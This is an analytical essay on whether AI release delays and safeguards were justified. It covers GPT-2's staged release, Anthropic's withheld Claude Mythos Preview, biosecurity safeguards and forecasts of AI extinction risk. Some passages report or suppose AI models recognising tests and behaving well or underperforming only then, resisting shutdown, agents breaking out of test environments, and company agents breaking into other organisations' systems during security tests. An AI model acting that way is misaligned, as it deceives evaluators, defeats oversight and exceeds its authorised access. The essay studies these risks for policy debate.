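OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four ways people might misuse a language model: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version of its model. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit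 how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that most academics who worked on language processing reacted badly to OpenAI withholding GPT-2, claiming that the model was nothing special and that the company was doing it for press coverage. An open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, asked the company to publish the model. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether withholding it was right, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

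Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He feared that GPT-2 would make it easy to fake public support for a cause, though he expected somebody to put a similar model online within a few months. Everyone in this first round of argument was judging the decision before its outcome was known.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions step by step and watching the effects of each. It also shared the largest versions with selected research partners.

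| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Four possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The partners' research gave some grounds for concern. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector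 alone. If GPT-2 wrote 1,000 of 100,000 posts and a detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 950 posts by GPT-2 and 4,950 by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written.

Other findings favoured release. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI had heard people discuss using GPT-2 for spam but had seen no cases of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

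The lack of misuse by November was weak evidence about the full GPT-2 model, because the public did not have it yet. Better evidence came afterwards, when anyone could download it. Unlike a flood watch, a delay ends, and people can then see what happens without it. The preparedness paradox is therefore less of a problem for GPT-2 than for the year 2000 repairs, though it still applies in part. The delay may have given websites time to prepare, and OpenAI noted in August that two other teams had adopted a similar staged release for their own models.

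### Clark, OpenAI and Brundage

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, reviewed the decision five years later. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out much later, and their effects were less severe than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use was producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. He thinks OpenAI went wrong partly by imagining misusers as skilled as itself. In practice, misuse spread once simple products such as ChatGPT let anyone use the technology.

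Clark mainly makes the first two of the three complaints that people mean by "overreaction", namely that the outcome was uneventful while GPT-2 was new and that the delay was unneeded. He also suspects that the delay backfired by making other people keener to build and publish their own models.

One of Clark's criticisms does bear on whether the delay was justified. OpenAI had studied how convincing its model's fake news was, but it warned about impersonation without running any experiments on it. This criticism would have been fair in February 2019, and EFF more or less made it then. But a shortage of experiments is a weak argument for publishing immediately, because the delay gave OpenAI's partners time to run some.

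Clark adds that training GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019, on a generous estimate, and $250 to $500 by 2024, so nobody could have controlled the technology for long. That is a good argument against keeping such models from the public for years, but OpenAI's plan lasted nine months.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. This comes close to calling the delay in releasing the model unjustified. But OpenAI also explained that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, to arrive in a sudden jump. A company could prepare for such a jump only by practising on weaker systems, so if OpenAI really expected one, it had a reason to practise on GPT-2.

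Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected publicly. He said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He accepted that publishing the model at once would probably have been fine, as things turned out, but denied that this made it responsible to do so on the information OpenAI had at the time.

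Clark and Brundage could both be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. They disagree more about how much evidence a company needs before it acts. Clark wants strong evidence for strong claims, while Brundage worries about a "burden of proof" under which companies keep releasing models until somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Part of this disagreement arises because Clark was drawing lessons for laws, which can last for decades. It is reasonable to require less evidence for holding back one model for a few months.

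The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Brundage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*: "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight." He argues that releasing a model gradually lets a company test whether the model is harmless while the company can still turn it off. This is only partly true of GPT-2, because OpenAI could cancel the next version but not recall one that people had already downloaded.

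Copying matters because it raises the action threshold, C / (eL). Suppose the delay cost other researchers $1 million in lost work, and serious misuse would have done $100 million of harm. If the delay would have prevented all of that harm, it was worth its cost at any probability of serious misuse above 1%. If it would have prevented only a tenth of the harm, because others would soon have published equivalent models, the threshold was 10%. OpenAI's expectations about copying therefore matter as much as how dangerous GPT-2 looked, though arguments about GPT-2 usually focus on the danger.

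Given what was known in February 2019, a short delay seems easy to defend. It had few downsides, nobody had seen a model write this well before, and publication could not be undone. The last three months of the delay are harder to defend as protection. By August several groups had their own versions of GPT-2. In November OpenAI wrote that larger models had since come out, but that it had kept to its schedule to give others a test case of a complete staged release. OpenAI's later description of GPT-2 as practice seems more accurate for those months than Brundage's account.

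### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not offer it to the public yet, because the model was too good at breaking into software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic gave far more concrete evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that an automated tool had tested five million times without catching the problem.

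Mythos Preview could also write exploits, which are attacks that use a software flaw. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. It planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing models like Mythos more widely.

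Critics doubted the evidence within days. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, argued that the Firefox test had left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops an attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. He also argued that models anyone could download could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

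The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar case in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 found over 500 serious flaws, so the ability was not new. The score on CyberGym, a standard test of reproducing known flaws, had risen from 66.6% to 83.1%, which Newport regards as solid progress but not a great leap.

Whether that counts as a leap depends on the measure. In the same CyberGym scores, the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. On the Firefox test, the number of working exploits rose about ninetyfold. The Firefox result is closer to the danger Anthropic described, because an attacker needs an exploit that works. But the test ran without the sandbox, so it does not show that the 181 exploits could take over an ordinary user's computer.

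Newport also cites an experiment in which AISLE, the company of the security researcher Stanislav Fort, showed eight cheap, downloadable models some faulty code from the FreeBSD operating system, often with hints. All eight recognised the flaw, which Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. But AISLE itself warned, in a passage a reader quoted beneath Newport's article, that a real search starts from the whole program with no hints.

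Finding a flaw in a whole program is much harder than recognising it when shown the relevant code. If a program has 10,000 sections and one contains a serious flaw, a model that recognises the flaw but also wrongly reports 5% of the sound sections would pass a test like Fort's. If it searched the whole program, it would report the real flaw along with about 500 false ones. Programmers who maintain free software had been receiving useless reports of this kind. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that the reports suddenly became good about a month before the announcement, which suggests that several models were improving at once. That supports both Anthropic's view that the danger was real and Marcus's view that Mythos was not far ahead of other models.

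### What two months could achieve

In June 2026 Anthropic released related models to the public with safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus wrote that the world had not ended and that a model too dangerous to release in April was now safe enough to sell. He noted that Clark and Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, and accused them of repeating a "Scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

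Marcus describes the sequence of events correctly, but it is little help in deciding whether the warning was honest. Any temporary delay ends in a release, and Anthropic had said in April that it planned a release. The quiet spring is also weak evidence, because criminals did not have the model during those two months. Even after June, the public had the related models only with safeguards, so nobody saw what an unrestricted release would have done, which makes Mythos harder to judge than GPT-2.

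A better test of the delay is how many flaws defenders had fixed by June that attackers would otherwise have used. Suppose defenders need 60 days to fix a flaw once they find it, and attackers who have the model need 20 days to turn the same flaw into an attack. If everyone gets the model on the same day and defenders find the flaw that day, users are exposed for 40 days. If defenders get the model 60 days early and find the flaw immediately, they finish the fix just as attackers start work, and users are never exposed. If defenders find the flaw 30 days into their head start, users are exposed for 10 days, instead of the 70 days they would have been exposed if attackers had also had the model from the start.

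This benefit depends on how long the head start lasts. If a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions after three weeks, the flaw found on the first day leaves users exposed for 19 days. The head start also does not protect a hospital that never installs the repair, and publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. A count of thousands of flaws found therefore does not show how much safer anyone became. Measuring that would require the number of flaws repaired by June, the share of users who installed the repairs, and an estimate of how soon attackers would have found the flaws anyway.

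Anthropic was trying to use a lead over its rivals that probably amounted to months at most. When Anthropic made its announcement, the developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding security flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports.

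Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents are good evidence that such models can attack real targets, which sceptics in April had reason to doubt. They help little in judging the delay, because the agents were the companies' own and no release policy would have stopped them.

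A short delay makes more sense for Mythos than it did for GPT-2. Defenders can fix a flaw in an operating system in a few weeks, and the fix works against every attacker. In 2019 nobody had a similar fix for fake news. Delaying Mythos also did little harm to the public, since most people who wanted an AI model could use another one during the two months.

Secrecy can still fail during a delay. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, intending to release the model itself later. Someone leaked the model 12 days after the service opened. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes this case, concludes that companies need to build protection against leaks into a staged release. Giving more than 50 organisations access to Mythos allowed more defenders to work on repairs, but also created more places from which someone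 could misuse the model or steal access to it.

### Biological safeguards

Anthropic tightened its protections against people using its AI models to make biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same when it released ChatGPT agent that July. Each company said it could no longer rule out that its model was dangerous, without claiming to have shown that it was.

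In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that many people could read as a verdict on this decision. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. In a further analysis that pooled the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

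The first two percentages correspond to four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it, which is too few successes to conclude that AI was useless and the safeguards an overreaction. If one more person with AI had succeeded, the rates would have been practically equal. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or nearly tripling the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

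The pooled estimate of 1.4 uses more of the data, but it is also uncertain, with an interval that includes both a reduction of a quarter and an increase of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues also made this estimate post hoc, choosing the analysis after the experiment. Researchers who can choose among several analyses may settle on one that happens to show an effect, so a post hoc estimate is a better reason to run another trial than to draw a firm conclusion.

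Even an exact result would not have decided whether the safeguards were worth their cost, because a very large possible loss can make a small increase in risk important. For example, novices without AI might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack that costs $1 trillion, and safeguards might prevent half of whatever risk AI adds. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the safeguards save an expected $20 million a year. If the true multiplier is 2.62, they save $81 million, and if it is 0.74, they save nothing because AI makes an attack less likely. These inputs are invented. The trial narrows down only the multiplier, and a biologist might change the 1 in 10,000 figure by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

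Hong and colleagues published their results months after the companies had acted, so the trial can help show whether the safeguards were needed, but not what the companies should have known in 2025. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it is also a poor guide to later models or to people with some laboratory training.

The companies' reasoning has a weakness that does not depend on the trial. Nobody can completely rule out a danger, so "we could not rule it out" would justify any precaution against anything. The statement is useful only when a company also says how large a risk it could not rule out and weighs that risk against the safeguards' drawbacks, which include refusing harmless questions from biologists and medical students. Safeguards that affect few people may be justified even when the probability of harm is very low, but if they seriously slow down vaccine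 research, the companies need better evidence than their own uncertainty.

A company can sometimes reduce that uncertainty cheaply. A trial with several hundred people costs much more than a questionnaire but much less than training a leading AI model. The companies were reasonable to adopt safeguards before such trials had produced results. They would have less excuse if they cited the same uncertainty for years without paying anyone to reduce it, as British officials did with mad cow disease.

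### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that says its model is dangerous also implies that the model is powerful, which may impress customers and investors more than the danger worries them. A rival explanation for the warnings is therefore that companies issue them for profit, not because they have found a danger. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement, and critics made the same accusation about the publicity around GPT-2 in 2019.

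A warning can be true even if the company issuing it has a commercial motive, but people should check the evidence before believing it. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create a buzz, but that he expected Anthropic's caution about Mythos to be warranted. Newport goes further and concludes that people should almost entirely discount the companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

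Companies also have commercial reasons to play down dangers. A model earns more when anyone can buy it, and a company that holds one back may lose customers to a competitor. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it might release even a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's criticism of its own caution over GPT-2, published a few weeks earlier, suited a company that wanted to release models quickly.

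Marcus told Nolan that this post, too, felt like "marketing" and was a way to hype artificial general intelligence. He may be right both times, but if a company's warnings and its later doubts about them both count as marketing, the charge is hard to test. To be useful, it has to imply that some things will happen and others will not.

| What to check | Expected if the company exaggerates to sell | Expected if it reports what it finds |
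|---|---|---|
| Claimed flaws that outside programmers examine | Many are trivial or false | Most are real and serious |
| Models that do badly on danger tests | The company says little about them | It publishes those results just as prominently |
| Business lost through the precaution | Little, because paying customers still get access | A substantial amount |
| The rule for holding a model back | The company chooses it after seeing the results | The company wrote it down beforehand and follows it every time |

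The evidence on Mythos is mixed. The FreeBSD flaw is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws, so outsiders can examine it, but confirming a few well-known flaws does not confirm thousands of others. Anthropic published its older model's failure to write exploits, but that failure also made the new model look more impressive. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, but once its partners' free use ran out, they were to pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

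Brockman's admission fits the marketing explanation less well, because a company that routinely exaggerates its models' abilities should not underestimate them. But it doesn't rule that explanation out, since "our models are even more capable than we thought" is also good publicity. The Next Web adds that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed this risk. Comparing the companies' estimates before each release with what their models later did could help separate the two explanations. If the companies were exaggerating, their estimates should be too high on average, and highest shortly before they raise money.

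Outsiders could make that comparison only if they had access to the models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board, instead of the developer, should decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors would not have to fear losing their access if they published something unflattering. Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos, including two of its investors, Amazon and Google. A neutral board could have given the same access to a few of the researchers who thought the danger was overblown, and asked them in April to find flaws in programs that nobody had searched yet.

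## Whether hindsight bias helps the case for acting early against AI catastrophe

People could count cases of GPT-2 misuse after its release, and they can count the software flaws that Mythos found. Some researchers want companies and governments to act now against the much larger danger that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Nothing like this has happened, so anyone who takes precautions against it may be accused of overreacting for decades. Pointing to hindsight bias may seem like a good defense against that accusation.

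### The argument for acting early

The argument for acting early starts from the size of the loss. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, whereas a town can rebuild after a flood and raise its riverbanks.

The case for acting early also rests on the claim that proof of the danger may come too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

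The evidence may be late partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous. The evidence may also be late because a new model may differ greatly from the last. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, told Nolan that learning from each release works best when companies release often and change little each time.

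Advocates also argue that precautions are easier to take now than they will be later. For example, a rule that applies before a company publishes a model delays the release somewhat, but no rule can recall the model once people have downloaded it.

Waiting has an advantage too, because people may learn that the danger isn't real and save their money. Suppose acting now costs 1, acting later costs 5, either would remove the danger completely, and the catastrophe would cost 1,000. Let p be the probability that the danger is real and q the probability that clear evidence of a real danger arrives in time. Someone who waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real, so waiting costs, on average,

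p × [5q + 1,000(1 − q)].

If the evidence is certain to arrive in time (q is 100%), acting now is cheaper only when p is above 20%. That threshold falls to about 1% if q is 90%, and to 0.2% if q is 50%. In this example, the chance of late evidence affects the threshold far more than the higher cost of acting later does.

That chance is hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covered evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems could not yet cause a permanent loss of control, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. The break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 suggest that at least some dangers produce warning signs before they become catastrophic.

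### Past alarms about technology

A common objection is that people have wrongly feared one disaster after another, such as overpopulation or global cooling. The usual reply is that people have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To draw a lesson about AI from these cases, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than missed warnings. Wildavsky's list of scares and the European Environment Agency's list of disasters can't show this, because Wildavsky and the agency both started with cases that suited their arguments.

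Someone who searches history for a false alarm will find one even if false alarms are rare, so finding one is almost no evidence about whether the next alarm is false. People who worry about AI sometimes make the same mistake when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed useful atomic energy in 1933, about a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which few people doubted, but it is not evidence that superhuman AI is near.

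Critics have a stronger case when they cite only past alarms about AI, since the same people often raised them by similar reasoning. But the uneventful release of GPT-2 barely counts against a warning about much more capable systems, because people who gave that warning did not expect a catastrophe in 2019 either. The smaller predictions are a better test. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Clark's own assessment that well-informed forecasts of AI risks do come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. Clark considers this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now. A precaution taken ten years early may be obsolete before the danger arrives.

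### What correcting the bias changes

Suppose a critic looks back on ten scares that never came true. On the evidence available at the time, each had a 10% chance of coming true. Hindsight bias leads him to remember each chance as 1%, so he concludes that people who raise alarms exaggerate tenfold and cuts his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

He has misread the record. Ten independent dangers with a 10% chance each will all fail to occur about 35% of the time, so the ten scares give him little reason to think that anyone exaggerated. Once he corrects his memory, he should return to an estimate close to 5%. But if the evidence about AI had originally led him to an estimate of only 0.01%, the same correction would take him back to 0.01%. Correcting for hindsight bias removes a bad reason for lowering his estimate, but he would need evidence about AI to raise it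 above where he started.

Correcting for hindsight bias also weakens some arguments for acting early, because the bias is probably stronger after harm than after an uneventful outcome. An advocate of early action who says anyone could have seen the danger of asbestos in 1898 may need to correct for hindsight more than a critic who mocks the cranberry scare.

Saying that people generally tend to ignore unpleasant risks doesn't help the case for acting early either, because a critic can reply that they generally tend to panic. Deciding which tendency to correct for requires a count of false alarms and missed warnings, which nobody has made.

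Hindsight bias does matter to the officials who have to decide. Nobody would be left to review a failure to prevent extinction, so every review of precautions against it will take place after humanity has survived. Officials can expect reviewers to underrate the danger, and should not base their decision on fear of ridicule. But they still need to know whether a precaution's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

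### Probabilities that nobody can check

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that anyone can estimate the probability this requires. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to be used this way. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen a catastrophic impact, because they have recorded thousands of small ones and understand the physics. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to extinction. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

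Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that telling this forecaster apart from a perfect one would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

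Those numbers are so high because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A more direct test needs far fewer questions. By the rule of three, if someone gave each of about 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happened, that would be strong evidence that the estimates were too high. This test could catch gross exaggeration, but it would require hundreds of questions about rare events, and skill at answering them might still not carry over to AI.

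Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low. In their view, those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof, and a liberal state should not restrict it based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

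One reply is that governments act on an implied probability even when they refuse to state one. A government that rejects a $1 billion precaution that would halve a $10 trillion loss is acting as if the loss had a probability below 0.02%. A reader of the essay also objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can hardly be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

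*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress but object to using forecasts of extinction, which nobody will ever be able to score.

A government could also work with a range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses belief and plausibility as the two ends of the range. Belief measures how much of the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how much is compatible with it. Complete ignorance gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, whereas a single probability of 50% could mean either ignorance or good evidence of an even chance. The range is a more honest summary of the evidence, but an official whose action threshold falls inside it still has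 to decide whether to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That is good advice where such policies exist, but it rules out any measure whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe. The river town's flood watch would fail this test, because a watch does no good if the river never floods.

### Powers that governments keep

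Clark was an early supporter of regulating the training of large models, but he now warns that "Policy is a ratchet". Governments rarely give powers back, so the power they are given today is the least they will have in future. This can raise the cost of a precaution. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI models costs $1 billion a year. If the government repeals it after three years without trouble, it costs $3 billion. If it lasts for thirty years, it costs $30 billion, and the probability of harm needed to justify it is about ten times as high for the same benefit.

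Clark's rule has exceptions, such as the American state laws that limited public health powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Legislators can also write an expiry date into a law, so that the powers it grants lapse unless they renew it. Neither would much reassure someone who fears that a government would use control over AI to stay in office, since such a government would renew the law.

Willison notes that Clark still supports one early measure, which is for governments to monitor how AI systems spread, affect society and become more capable. Monitoring requires much less government power than licensing, and it makes early evidence more likely. In the earlier example, raising the chance of timely evidence from 50% to 90% raised the threshold for acting immediately from 0.2% to about 1%. Good monitoring therefore weakens the case for drastic precautions now.

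### Small probabilities of enormous losses

The action threshold, C / (eL), shrinks towards zero as the avoidable loss L grows. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might otherwise have lived, which makes L so large that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

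A rule like that cannot guide anyone. It would support both a ban on advanced AI, because AI might cause extinction, and a crash programme to build it, because AI might prevent extinction from another cause. Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle applies here too, since each course carries some risk.

Many people who worry about AI can reply that they don't rely on tiny probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% is reasoning more like a householder buying fire insurance than like someone accepting Pascal's wager. The objection does succeed against anyone who says a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough to justify acting early.

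Analysts can also keep L finite by counting only people now alive, and they can compare precautions with each other. A very large L increases the value of every measure against extinction, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide which ones are likely to work.

### One threshold and two groups of forecasters

The best-known estimates predate ChatGPT. They come from a tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). According to Hadshar, it ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* gives the experts' figure as 3.9%, which would not change the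 comparison below.

Suppose a government values the lives of 8 billion people at $10 million each, close to the figure that American regulators use. Extinction would then cost $80,000 trillion. Suppose also that three precautions, which differ only in cost, would each reduce the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its size, so that eL is $80 trillion for each.

| Cost of the precaution | Action threshold | At the AI experts' 3% | At the superforecasters' 0.38% |
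|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0125% | Justified | Justified |
| $1 trillion | 1.25% | Justified | Overreaction |
| $10 trillion | 12.5% | Overreaction | Overreaction |

In the middle row, the two groups would reach opposite verdicts before anything had happened, so neither could blame the other's verdict on hindsight. The AI experts would also disagree among themselves, because a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more.

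The results in the table depend just as much on how well the precaution works. If it reduced the risk by a hundredth instead of a thousandth, the threshold for spending $1 trillion would fall to 0.125%, and both medians would justify the expense. Debating whether a particular law would work could therefore change more verdicts than further debate about the probability of extinction.

Estimates of "catastrophe" need even more care, because the word covers very different losses. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations took no extra precautions. But $100 billion of damage was enough to count as catastrophic, so those figures aren't comparable with the tournament's estimates of extinction.

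### What the forecasters learned from each other

The tournament rewarded people for sharing their best arguments, yet after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would show they were wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

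In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried again in April and May 2023 with people chosen because they disagreed. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Participants read, wrote forecasts and talked over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

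The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not why they changed their minds. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between the groups well, because each could summarise the other's case accurately.

Both groups gave a median probability of about 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Their forecasts of severe harm,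 such as extinction or a major fall in population, were much closer over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. A negative answer would reassure the concerned participants. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of their best questions to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 points.

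People will therefore probably still disagree in 2030 about whether the precautions of the 2020s were justified. Better questions might help a little. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters and produced 75 questions, which they rated by how much the answers should change a person's view. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and would move to 30% if a test found a certain ability in an AI system and to 5% if it did not. If she thinks the test has a one-in-five chance of finding the ability, her estimate is consistent (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%), and either result would change her view. A question that would move her only to 11% or 9% is hardly worth asking.

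Short-term results have not yet shown whether experts or superforecasters are more trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that users of these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. But the questions also covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and accuracy over three years may not extend to 2100. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

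### Promises and forecasts made beforehand

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated sign of danger appears. The river town might promise to wake everyone on the riverside streets if an upstream gauge passes three metres. Residents could debate the three-metre threshold in autumn, then check in spring whether the river had reached it and whether the crew had kept the promise.

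Such promises let people cooperate without agreeing on the probability of disaster. Suppose a company promises to pause, at a cost of $1 billion, if a test finds a certain ability. A sceptic who gives that result a 2% chance expects the promise to cost $20 million, while someone who gives it a 50% chance expects it to cost $500 million and thinks it well worth the money. Both can support the promise if they agree that the result would justify a pause. The cruxes from the forecasting studies are good candidates for such triggers, since participants said in advance which results would change their minds.

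The *International AI Safety Report* counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they planned to manage risks as their models improved. Most such measures are voluntary. A comment on the report carried by AAP, the Australian news agency, recommends if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a precaution if a specified warning sign appears, but adds that risk management still has few quantitative benchmarks. Without a benchmark, a company can decide after seeing a result whether it counts as the warning sign. The commitment also fails if the sign never appears, for instance because a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability.

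A recorded forecast includes an estimate of how much the precaution should achieve, which the promise leaves out. Before a pause, a company could write down that its agents have a 20% chance of breaking out of their test environment in the next three months with the old controls, and a 4% chance with the new ones. Three months without a breakout would prove little about either number. Over many such forecasts, an outsider could check the company's calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. But the 20% figure describes what would have happened under the old controls, so the company would have to test it separately.

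### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

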